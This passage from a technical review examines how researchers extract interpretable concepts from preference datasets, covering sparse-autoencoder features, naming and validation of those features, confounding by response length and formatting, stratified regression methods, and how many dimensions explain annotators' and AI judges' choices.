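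They ran a similar analysis on Reddit's legal advice forum alone and found much narrower features. One contrasted detailed advice with simply telling the user to contact the police, and another contrasted formal legal or medical processes with suggestions such as surveillance technology and lawsuits. But a narrow dataset doesn't guarantee narrow features. On the forum about academic life, many features tracked how wordy and formal the responses were.

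### Larger dictionaries and rare concepts

Jiang and colleagues used an existing dictionary of 65,536 features, about 2,000 times as many as WIMHF's. WIMHF learns a new dictionary for each dataset and describes only how paired responses differ. The larger dictionary was trained on a million chatbot conversations and represents a language model's internal activity as it reads each word fragment, so it has to cover almost any topic.

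The rarer a concept is in the text used to train a dictionary of this kind, the larger the dictionary usually seems to need to be before the concept gets its own feature. A concept can therefore be very rare in the dataset under study and still have a feature, if it was common enough in the training text. WIMHF lacks this advantage because it learns its features from the dataset it describes.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether their dictionary could detect rare patterns. They added ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. They then looked for pairs of features that had unrelated names but occurred together more often than expected by chance. This method recovered the artificial correlations. A language model that read all the texts and listed correlations found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

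The same method found a very specific pattern in the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts occurred with features for "hope" in the responses, because the phrase "I hope it is correct" appeared in answers to mathematics problems. Tulu-3 had learned to write the phrase, sometimes even when answering coding questions. The language model baseline did not find the correlation.

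In both cases, the score compared how often two features occurred together with how often they would do so by chance, so neither had to be common. By contrast, the pipeline that Jiang and colleagues used to compare models considers only features whose frequency differs by more than three percentage points, so it would drop a feature for form numbers with a frequency of 0.4%. A large dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a specific concept, but later stages can still remove that feature.

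A dictionary can also lack concepts for reasons unrelated to frequency. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the dictionary built by Goodfire had descriptions. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because the company had removed many features for harmful content. A pipeline using this dictionary might have trouble finding a preference for unsafe answers, like the one on Chatbot Arena.

Larger dictionaries also bring a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a large dictionary has one feature for specific detail and another for form numbers. A tax answer that names a form would use both, taking up two of the few features allowed to be active. Training can free one of them by building the general property into the form feature, so that the general feature stays at zero whenever an answer names a form. The dictionary still represents the specific concept, but the general feature now misses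 some answers that give specific detail, so the name "provides specific detail" is too broad for it.

Jiang and colleagues list absorption as a weakness of their approach but don't measure its effect. A coarse prefix like WIMHF's is one way to reduce it. The first eight features have to reconstruct the embedding without the others, so the general ones must still activate on tax answers even when a specialised feature covers them. However, this uses a quarter of WIMHF's dictionary for coarse differences.

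### Prediction against interpretability

The features that predict choices best are often hard to name. Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of extracting 32 features from their pooled pairs. They counted how many features got a name that passed a statistical test, and used AUC to measure how well all 32 predicted the choices of their three judge models. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

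One of the methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Peng and colleagues note that PCA minimises reconstruction error among purely linear autoencoders, so it favours frequent and strong differences for the same reason an SAE does. But PCA doesn't require sparsity, so each component usually has a nonzero value for every pair and can mix many properties.

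| Method | Features with a valid name, of 32 | AUC across the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on the difference between responses | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SAE on the difference between responses | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| 128-feature SAE, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Supervised network, then SAE | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The comparison between PCA and the SAE shows the benefit of sparsity. The SAE produced more than four times as many features with valid names as PCA did, and its AUC was at most 0.02 lower. The larger SAE, a partial test of dictionary size, had four times as many features to choose from, but selecting the most predictive ones barely improved prediction and left fewer that could be named. This supports the choice of a small dictionary in WIMHF, although a count of valid names doesn't measure how specific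 they are.

The supervised methods start with a neural network that learns to predict a judge's choices. PCA or an SAE then converts the 32 numbers in the network's next-to-last layer into features. The AUC is much higher, but at most six features have valid names. One likely reason is that the network combines the 32 numbers into a single score for each response, so training doesn't reward keeping different properties separate. Some features may track little more than the judge's overall approval. An accurate name for such a feature would be "better", which is evaluative and uninformative to a developer.

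Wedgwood and colleagues take the gap in AUC as a sign that the relation between embedding differences and judgments is strongly nonlinear. For example, a property might help in one context and hurt in another, which a weighted sum can't represent. But the supervised networks' input also included the prompt and its interaction with each response, which the other methods lacked. The difference between two responses isn't enough to determine which one answers the question.

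The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effects of seeing the prompt and training on the judge's choices. Movva and colleagues found that embedding the prompt together with each response didn't help to predict human preferences. This is weak evidence that the prompt is unimportant, because if they subtracted one embedding from the other as usual, much of what the prompt added would have cancelled out.

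Whatever its cause, the gap means the 18 named features leave out many of the judges' reasons. Some of those reasons may apply only to certain prompts, such as a preference for responses that name the form when the user asks how to file something. A method that isn't given the prompt can only record this as a general preference for detail.

### Names broader than their features

A specific feature can still receive a generic name. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey methods for naming the parts of language models and report that the names are often too broad. In their illustration of the usual procedure, three texts about childhood memories, appreciation for the power of science and a rewarding career lead to the description "Personal experiences or opinions". Many narrower descriptions would also fit all three texts, and the examples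 alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

WIMHF's naming model reads five pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values. This gives it more evidence than ICAI's proposer, which reads one pair, and the five pairs have at least one thing in common. But any broad enough name will fit all five, and the prompt contains no pairs where the feature is inactive, which could rule such a name out.

The check that follows is also weak on this point, because Movva and colleagues drew all 300 test pairs from those where the feature is active. Wedgwood and colleagues used 100 pairs where it is strongly active and told the validator to choose one of the two responses whenever possible.

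In a dataset with more tax questions, a feature for form numbers might be active in 400 of 10,000 pairs, and the naming model might call it "provides specific detail". If the response that names the form also gives more detail in all 400 pairs, the name passes the check easily. But if one response also gives more detail in 4,600 of the other 9,600 pairs, the name has a recall of 100% and a precision of only 8%, in the terms used for HypotheSAEs. Adding 300 pairs where the feature is inactive to the check would make the mismatch obvious, because the validator would find a difference in detail in about 144 of them.

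Checking only active pairs catches some broad names. If the response without the form gave more detail in other ways, the validator would disagree with the feature and the correlation would fall. However, with 32 features and 300 pairs, a correlation of only about 0.18 is statistically significant under WIMHF's correction for multiple tests. Movva and colleagues say that most of their descriptions do much better than the test requires. The test is harder for rare features to pass, because a feature active in only 40 pairs would need a correlation of nearly 0.5.

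Jiang and colleagues name each feature using ten random examples where it is active and ten where it isn't, and ask for the most specific property that only the active examples share. A broad name that fits half of all texts will fit about five of the inactive examples, which gives the naming model evidence against it. But random examples seldom include near misses. For a feature that is active when an answer names a tax form, a near miss would be a detailed tax answer that names no form. Feldhus and Kopf describe tests that use near misses as distractors.

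A broad name can mislead readers even when the feature and its measured effect are correct. WIMHF estimates effects from the feature's values and reports them beside the name. If naming a form raised the win rate by 20 points, readers would see that gain credited to "provides specific detail", which might have almost no effect in the other 4,600 pairs. Movva and colleagues call their descriptions a starting point and advise users to read examples across the range of a feature's values.

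Better naming models may not remove the problem. Feldhus and Kopf note that descriptions change with the prompt and the model that writes them, and they list these models' biases as an open question. They also point to methods that give one feature several descriptions. With such methods, a feature that covers statutes, forms and deadlines could have all three names instead of a single phrase broad enough to include them.

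## Confounding by length and style

A concept can make it through proposing, scoring, merging and naming and still not be the reason for annotators' choices. It may predict those choices only because it tends to occur with a confounder, another property that annotators respond to, such as length. Longer answers are usually more thorough, more structured and more professional in tone, so if annotators favour longer answers for any reason, all three concepts will look accurate.

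### How a label picks up an effect from length

Suppose that annotators ignore thoroughness, that the longer response wins 60% of the time in 10,000 pairs, and that the validator picks the longer response as the more "thorough" one in 90% of them. In the 9,000 pairs where the thorough response is longer, it wins 5,400 times. In the other 1,000, it is shorter and wins 400 times. "Thorough" therefore matches 5,800 of the annotators' labels, an accuracy of 58%, even though thoroughness has no effect on those labels. If the two responses in each pair had the same length, its accuracy would be 50%.

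The same calculation works for any label. If the label points to the longer response in a share *q* of the pairs, and the longer response wins a share *w* of them, the label's accuracy *a* follows from:

2*a* − 1 = (2*q* − 1)·(2*w* − 1)

| Label (invented figures) | Points to the longer response | Accuracy | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90% | 58% | 16 |
| Well explained | 85% | 57% | 14 |
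| Helpful | 80% | 56% | 12 |
| Professional | 75% | 55% | 10 |
| Concise | 10% | 42% | −16 |

All five labels are far beyond the usual threshold of 2, so a pipeline could return several different-sounding reasons for a single preference about length. Testing the labels on new pairs from the same source wouldn't expose the problem, because length would predict the choices there too.

The pairs where the more thorough response is shorter help distinguish a preference for length from a preference for thoroughness. If annotators ignored length and chose the more thorough response 62.5% of the time, the longer response would still win 60% of all pairs, because it is usually the more thorough one. But the more thorough response would win about 625 of the 1,000 pairs where it is shorter, instead of the 400 expected if annotators ignored thoroughness and chose the longer response 60% of the time.

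Length can confound a concept only if it is related to both the concept and the choices. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes a case where one of these relationships is almost absent. On pairs of short scenarios about utilitarian judgments, every reward model preferred the longer text. But the two scenarios averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words, and the models' estimated accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their raw accuracy.

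### Length, formatting and tone in current data

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis which found that reward models scored longer responses higher even when the extra text didn't help. GPT-4 also favoured longer answers when judging responses of similar quality. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues responded with a length-controlled win rate, which fits a regression to the judge's choices and removes the estimated contribution of length. This brought the model rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena. Newer evidence shows that the effects of length vary a great deal.

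The most recent large set of human votes comes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where people choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes. They measured how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a property than the other answer, after accounting for which model wrote each.

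| Property | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The last column uses slightly fewer votes and limits the influence of extreme values. An 11% increase in odds raises an even chance of winning to about 53%, so these effects are modest. The drop from column to column matters more for concept discovery. Net votes and similar scores test every concept alone, so each concept's score also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Which model wrote the answer is also a confounder. Without adjusting for it, the full analysis would give an estimate of 29.1% for bold type instead of 11.0%.

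*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a "consistent but modest" length effect in human preference data. Preferred responses also had a slightly more positive tone, but length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on their own.

Preferences about tone and layout can also vary by dataset and annotator. Movva and colleagues found that informal language raised the predicted win rate by 7 points on Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points on PRISM. On Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

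Not all reward models favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models instead penalised the padded answers. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

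Pairs of responses where human preference and surface style conflict can show which of the two a reward model follows. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a test from Arena votes, using pairs where people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted response. The test can't show what people prefer in general, because it leaves out the pairs where they chose that response.

Language models also validate concepts, so their preferences can affect a concept's measured accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of equally good responses. In some pairs, the responses had the same content, but one used Markdown and the other plain prose. In others, one response was about 2.8 times as long but no better. The scores below are the share of pairs where the judge chose the formatted or longer response, minus the share where it chose the other.

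| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. A validator with this bias might vote for the formatted response whenever a principle contains the word "clearer". The principle would then look accurate on Chatbot Arena, where annotators like formatting. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current validators may have different biases.

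In real data, too, one surface difference can produce many features. For example, Wedgwood and colleagues found features for wordiness and formality on the Reddit forum about academic life. A reader of the feature list could easily count these as many separate disagreements between GPT-5.1 and the users, when one or two differences in style might explain most of them.

### Controlling for length in a regression

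WIMHF tries to remove the effect of length before reporting a feature's effect. For each feature, Movva and colleagues take the pairs where it is active and fit a logistic regression:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + β·*D* + γ·*x*)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. *D* is 1 if response A has more of the property and 0 if response B does, and *x* is the difference in word count, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient γ captures the effect of length, and β captures what the feature adds. The reported effect is a change in win rate:

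change in win rate = average of [σ(α + β + γ·*x*) − σ(α + γ·*x*)]

This compares the model's predictions for the same pairs, with the same lengths, when *D* is 1 and when it is 0. In the example with 10,000 pairs, "thorough" has a 16-point change in win rate without controls, because the response wins 58% of the time with the property and 42% without it. If the regression also included which response was longer, the change would be zero. Markdown formatting on Chatbot Arena still had a 19-point effect after the control, so a linear effect of word count can't explain it.

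Features that describe length itself are harder to interpret. The Arena results include "gives terse responses", with an estimated effect of +5 points. For a given difference in word count, the model predicts a higher win rate for the response that this feature marks as terse, so the effect doesn't mean that Arena users like short answers.

The control also assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by only 6.3% among longer ones. A straight line fits such data poorly, so some of the effect of length can be wrongly attributed to concepts related to it.

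Suppose half the pairs differ by 50 words and half by 250, and the longer response wins 60% of the time in both halves. "Thorough" again points to the longer response in 90% of pairs and has no effect of its own. After a linear control for length, it still appears to have an effect of about 9 points, down from 16. A straight line that fits the 250-word pairs underestimates the effect of a 50-word difference, and the regression attributes the shortfall to "thorough". Sorting the pairs into bands by length difference, or fitting a curve, would remove this error.

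Controlling for word count also leaves in any part of formatting or tone that doesn't vary with word count. Wedgwood and colleagues use the same regression as WIMHF, which could remove much of the wordiness from their academic-advice features but not the formality. A single coefficient also can't describe a length preference that changes with the prompt. If users want long answers to requests for explanations and short answers to simple factual questions, the coefficient may average out to near zero, and the regression would then barely control for length in either group.

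A developer who acts on discovered concepts by correcting only for length can introduce other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalised long responses. The responses became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Neither side effect appeared in training without the penalty. "Is overly lengthy" ranked first by net votes among the hand-picked Arena principles of Findeis and colleagues. Developers who get a similar result should check what else changes when they penalise length.

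### When the control removes a real effect

Useful detail often makes an answer longer. For example, an answer about changing an address is better if it also explains where to send the form and how long the change will take, but these additions increase its length. Controlling for length can then hide the property that annotators care about.

This is most likely when the validator measures the concept poorly. Suppose people choose the response with more useful detail 62.5% of the time and don't care about length. The more detailed response is longer in 90% of pairs, and the validator identifies it correctly in 80%. Before any control, "gives useful detail" shows an effect of 15 points. If the regression also includes which response is longer, that estimate falls to about 7 points and length appears to have an effect of about 17 points. This happens because length is a more reliable sign of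 detail than the validator's votes. With a perfect validator, the regression would attribute the whole effect to detail.

In this example the longer response wins 60% of the time, just as it did when annotators cared only about length, so we can't distinguish the two cases by the overall win rate. Lamparth and colleagues note that length may be involved in several mechanisms at once and that preference data alone isn't enough to fully identify which properties have a causal effect. Movva and colleagues likewise describe their features as correlates of people's choices, not necessarily causes.

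There is good evidence that length sometimes reflects quality. Soumik also tested pairs in which one response was a truncated copy of the other. All five judges, including the two that showed no preference for padding, usually chose the complete version, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. According to an older analysis described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. As Fein and colleagues report, Bu and colleagues observed in 2025 that existing corrections for length bias often go too far and lead to poor performance.

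*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images, where the more informative answer is usually the longer one. The judges scored above 65% on data where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. A judge that ignored the images and always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the same data. When the researchers raised the share of misleading pairs to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than chance. A concept such as "informative" can therefore look accurate on one mix of pairs and fail on another.

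Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting for style makes a chatbot ranking better reflect the models' abilities. For the 38 models with scores on a broad index of AI capabilities, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the index. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The difference between the raw and formatting-adjusted figures is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the adjustment does harm, but the results show that adjusting doesn't necessarily make a ranking more accurate. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, and a discovery pipeline could likewise report each concept's effect with and without the adjustment.

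### Comparing texts within strata

Length is only one possible confounder. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai give an example from US politics. Language about national parks appears to predict a politician's party, but mainly because some states have far more public land than others. Their method lets researchers name background variables (covariates) and then looks for differences within each group of texts that share the same covariate values.

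The method builds on HypotheSAEs, which normally selects features with a lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero and so keeps only a few features. Xu and colleagues change this selection stage in two ways.

The simpler change is demeaning, which subtracts the stratum's average from every feature value and every label before fitting the lasso:

adjusted feature = feature − average feature in the stratum

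adjusted label = label − average label in the stratum

Suppose there are 1,000 speeches from western states and 1,000 from elsewhere. Republicans give 70% of the western speeches and 40% of the others. Speakers from both parties mention parks in 20% of western speeches and 2% of the others. Republicans then give 148 of the 220 speeches that mention parks, or 67%, compared with 55% of all speeches. But within each region, the parties mention parks equally often. Demeaning removes the differences between regions, so the association between party and parks disappears.

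Demeaning alone still lets the largest strata dominate, so Xu and colleagues also weight each text in inverse proportion to the size of its stratum. Small strata then count about as much as large ones, which makes a concept found mainly in a small stratum more likely to be selected.

Both adjustments assume that a difference points the same way in every stratum. If it doesn't, the researchers use interactions, which multiply each feature *z* by a covariate *C*:

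score = β·*z* + γ·*z*·*C* + δ·*C*

When *C* is 0, the feature's effect is β, and when *C* is 1, it is β + γ. A feature with β = 1 and γ = −2 has opposite effects in the two strata, which would cancel out in an ordinary regression if the strata were the same size. The method can still select this feature because it ranks each feature by the largest absolute value among its main effect and interactions. However, every covariate adds another full set of variables, most of them zero for any given text.

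### Tests with known answers

Xu and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress. They built two collections, A and B, each with 1,200 summaries on the same six topics, three about government and the economy and three about social policy. Within each topic, the two collections covered different subtopics. For example, the health bills in A might be about mental health and those in B about the drug industry. The task was to find the three subtopic differences within social policy. The covariates marked which summaries belonged to each social policy topic, but not their subtopics.

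A ratio *r* set the share of social policy topics in A, and B had the opposite proportions. At *r* = 0.20, A had 240 summaries about social policy and 960 about government and the economy, while B had 960 and 240. The most obvious difference between the collections was then their mix of topics, which was the confounder. The researchers used F1 to score how well each method's three hypotheses picked out the same texts as the correct descriptions.

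| Method | *r* = 0.50 | *r* = 0.35 | *r* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming model given the correct contrast | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.684 |
| Demeaned and reweighted lasso | 0.533 | 0.605 | 0.534 |
| Demeaned lasso | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.378 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| Random labels | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.228 |
| Lasso with interactions | 0.280 | 0.226 | 0.211 |
| Language model shown texts and covariates | 0.410 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
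| Language model shown texts only | 0.325 | 0.155 | 0.090 |

For the random-label baseline, the researchers drew 20 texts, split them arbitrarily into "positive" and "negative" halves, and asked the naming model what set the halves apart. The halves had no systematic difference, but the model's descriptions still scored 0.228 at *r* = 0.20. The ordinary lasso, which used the real labels, scored 0.230, so its hypotheses described the target differences about as well as those from arbitrary labels.

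Xu and colleagues caution that random labels don't give a strict lower bound, because any sample of bills contains topical clues that can earn partial credit. The baseline also skips feature selection, so it shows what the naming model returns from an arbitrary contrast, not what the full pipeline would return on shuffled labels.

Demeaning alone raised the score to 0.378, and adding reweighting raised it to 0.534. The lasso with interactions did no better than random labels in this test, probably because it had to estimate too many effects from too few texts.

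Telling a language model about the covariates wasn't enough. One version of the baseline was given 100 texts from each collection, each labelled with its covariates, and told to look for patterns within strata as well as overall. At *r* = 0.20, it scored 0.080, compared with 0.090 for the version without covariates. Changing the number of texts or replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 did not consistently improve the results. Putting length in an ICAI proposer's prompt might therefore do little to control for it, although the study did not test preference pairs.

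In a second experiment, the differences between A and B reversed over time. Five subtopics appeared in A and five in B before 2011, and they swapped places afterwards. With time period as the covariate, the lasso with interactions scored 0.576, compared with 0.362 for the ordinary lasso and 0.381 for random labels. Demeaning with reweighting, the best method in the first experiment, scored only 0.335, as expected from a method that assumes differences keep the same direction. Researchers therefore need some idea of whether a preference reverses before they choose a method.

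### Expert ratings and unknown confounders

Real data has no known correct answers, so Xu and colleagues asked two experts per dataset to rate how helpful the hypotheses were on a scale from 1 to 5. One dataset contained congressional speeches, with a covariate separating policy discussion from procedure. The other contained transcripts of mathematics lessons, labelled by how well the teacher dealt with students' errors, with classroom behaviour management as the covariate.

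The ordinary lasso and the demeaned, reweighted version each produced ten hypotheses per dataset, and most of them matched. The researchers compared only the hypotheses unique to one method. Those from the adjusted method had an average rating of 3.10, compared with 2.50 for those from the ordinary lasso. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each method had only five unique hypotheses across both datasets.

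Adjusting for a confounder can change what the hypotheses are about without making all of them useful. On the lesson transcripts, two of the ordinary lasso's three unique hypotheses were about managing the classroom, such as handing out papers and putting away materials. The adjusted method instead returned the hypothesis that better lessons had students explaining concepts to one another in small groups. It also returned a very specific hypothesis about long discussions of units of weight, but these discussions were almost equally common in the better and worse lessons.

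The main limitation is that researchers must already know what to adjust for. Xu and colleagues state that their methods can't discover which covariates matter or correct for omitted ones. The methods also need categories, so researchers have to divide a continuous variable such as length into bands. If they use too many bands or covariates, some strata will contain too few texts for a reliable comparison.

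Researchers have studied length for years, but other surface properties can matter just as much. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, more than bold type or length did. Vocabulary variety was almost unrelated to length, so controlling for word count would not remove its effect. A pipeline might then report that effect as a preference for "engaging" or "well written" answers.

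## When the data themselves are generic

Even a perfect pipeline would sometimes return a generic list. Suppose one of the two answers to every tax question were garbled. Annotators would pick the readable one, and "clearer" would correctly explain their choices, even if they also cared about form numbers.

When Movva and colleagues ran WIMHF on the preference data for Tulu-3, the two features with the largest positive effects were "uses coherent, fluent language" (43 points) and "directly answers the prompt with substantive, context-relevant content" (41 points). The model that named the features may have chosen broad wording, but it can't have created these effects. The data combine answers from the model being trained with answers from other sources, so some pairs probably contained a broken answer.

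### Only differences between responses can appear

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt and responses)

The second term determines the measurable preferences, because annotators can only choose between differences that the responses contain. The third determines the expressed preferences.

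How developers generate responses therefore affects which concepts a pipeline can find. PRISM and Community Alignment show this because both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. WIMHF's features for PRISM mostly describe style, tone and refusal, such as whether a response engages with a question about abortion at all. The largest positive effect, 44 points, was for an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgment.

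In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses to reflect diverse values, the features describe content, such as luxury or budget travel, social justice, and practical steps or changes of mindset. Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods probably caused this difference. The two groups of annotators also wrote different prompts, so the comparison isn't controlled.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, provides a more direct test. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about 60 everyday chatbot prompts. For each prompt, participants chose between a default response and three others selected to represent different values. The analysis used two scales from international values research. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic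 and physical security ("survival") to self-expression.

People's choices varied widely on both scales, even within one country. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expression ends, a region that included only 41% of the participants. When a model generated four responses independently, on average 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival one. Asking for four responses that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Raising the temperature did not consistently help.

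Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith. If all the candidate responses are secular, these people still have to choose one, perhaps the warmest or clearest. A pipeline that returns "warm and clear" would then describe their choices correctly, but it couldn't discover their preference for a religious answer. Training has the same problem. Four standard methods did poorly at teaching models values like these from independently sampled responses, even when those came from 21 models. All four did much better with responses from one model that had been told to vary its values.

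Large gaps in quality between responses can have a similar effect, since annotators may have little reason to consider anything else when one response is much better. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) found that clarity, thoroughness and accuracy dominated the explanations for Chatbot Arena votes. They attribute this partly to the wide range of models, including GPT-4 and many much weaker ones, and partly to the large share of technical and factual questions. If they are right, comparisons between today's leading models should produce fewer generic explanations.

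### How many concepts explain the choices

A short list may also be correct because annotators' choices depend on only a few properties. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a 2025 workshop paper, applied sparse autoencoders to six preference datasets and reported that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal that text embeddings can predict.

Movva and colleagues measured this share against a stronger standard, a reward model that they trained on each dataset. They calculated how much of its improvement over guessing the SAE features could match:

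share = (AUC of features − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of reward model − 0.5)

The table includes shares calculated from their published AUCs.

| Dataset | SAE features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share matched by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
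| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On Arena, 32 features predict votes almost as well as the reward model, and only seven of the 22 with valid names had a significant effect. But a short list doesn't have to be generic. The largest effects were for refusing a request, cautious and noncommittal framing, and Markdown formatting, all more specific than "helpful". The workshop paper's example of a concept, "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", is also fairly specific.

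The shares probably overstate how much a reader could learn from the list. The predictions use the numerical values of all 32 features, including those without a valid name, so a person with only the names would predict less well. The 93% on Arena is also a share of a small improvement, because the reward model's AUC was only 0.716. The preferences it failed to predict may reflect random variation between voters, or reasons that neither the features nor the reward model captured.

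HH-RLHF leaves the most room for undiscovered concepts. The reward model's AUC is 0.202 higher than the features' AUC. About 0.060 of this gap arises when the SAE compresses the embeddings into 32 features, and a larger dictionary might recover part of that. The other 0.142 is the difference between the full embeddings and the reward model, so better names or a larger dictionary couldn't recover it.

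Some of the missing signal seems to depend on how the response fits the prompt. Movva and colleagues raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674 by adding interactions between the prompt and response embeddings. They suggest that part of the remaining signal may be whether a response is correct for its particular prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues' supervised networks, which also took the prompt as input, predicted much better than named features. But a reward model may also combine many weak cues that no short phrase could describe, so a gap in prediction doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

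Responses can differ in more ways than seem necessary to predict which one annotators will choose. Increasing WIMHF's dictionary from 32 to 128 features raised the number of distinct features on Community Alignment from 24 to 72. Larger dictionaries hardly improved prediction, so the extra features may be irrelevant to annotators, or they may matter in too few pairs to affect the average.

### Counting the dimensions of preference

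Vodrahalli and colleagues tried to count the dimensions of preference more directly. They showed GPT-4o 18,319 Arena pairs, each with its label, and asked it which preferences could explain each choice. This produced 4,469 different phrases, which GPT-4o sorted into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, and these contained over 89% of the phrases. Clarity applied to 48% of pairs and thoroughness to 39%.

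That 89% is the share of phrases that fit into the 21 categories, not the share of choices that those preferences explain. Broader categories can hold more phrases, and "clarity" alone held 474. In one example, the detailed reason for a choice was a "single-line lambda function", a compact piece of code, but the category was "conciseness". The 1% cut-off, like ICAI's 10% cut-off, removes rare categories, which would include tax forms in the running example.

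To check their results, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people 20 pairs of responses each and asked them to select reasons why someone else might have preferred the winning response. The raters selected the detailed phrase that GPT-4o had written for the pair more than 70% of the time, and "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time. The researchers take the second figure as evidence that their categories cover over 90% of real preferences. But the raters were explaining strangers' choices and could select several reasons from a list, so they could have selected a plausible generic reason that hadn't influenced the original voter.

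In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing either of two options, condensed the reasons into named dimensions, and located each dimension in the embeddings. For language model responses, 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in how the embeddings differed. That is 14% of the most that any 15 directions could capture, which implies a maximum of about 43%. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, named dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation.

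The 6% figure measures variation among the options rather than its effect on people's choices. It also comes from options drawn at random from the whole collection, so some of the variation is between topics. In real preference pairs, both options answer the same prompt. A small share of the variation can still matter a great deal to people's choices. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that models using the named dimensions predicted new choices better than models using random directions.

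A single concept like "better" is probably not enough to describe people's preferences. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses. They report separate directions for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and humour, which a developer can weight differently for different users. These qualities are still broad, so a method that finds several independent dimensions can still return generic concepts.

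### Choosing by overall impression

Annotators may form a general impression of each response without weighing any particular property. If so, "better overall" would be close to the real reason for their choices, and more specific properties would affect those choices only through the general impression.

The halo effects described earlier are evidence of this in language model judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed GPT-4o's scores on Arena-Hard Auto to see which criteria varied together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one underlying factor, which the paper calls "Quality", with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 (the maximum is 1). Conciseness and safety depended little on it. These are one model's scores, so they can't show that people judge the same way.

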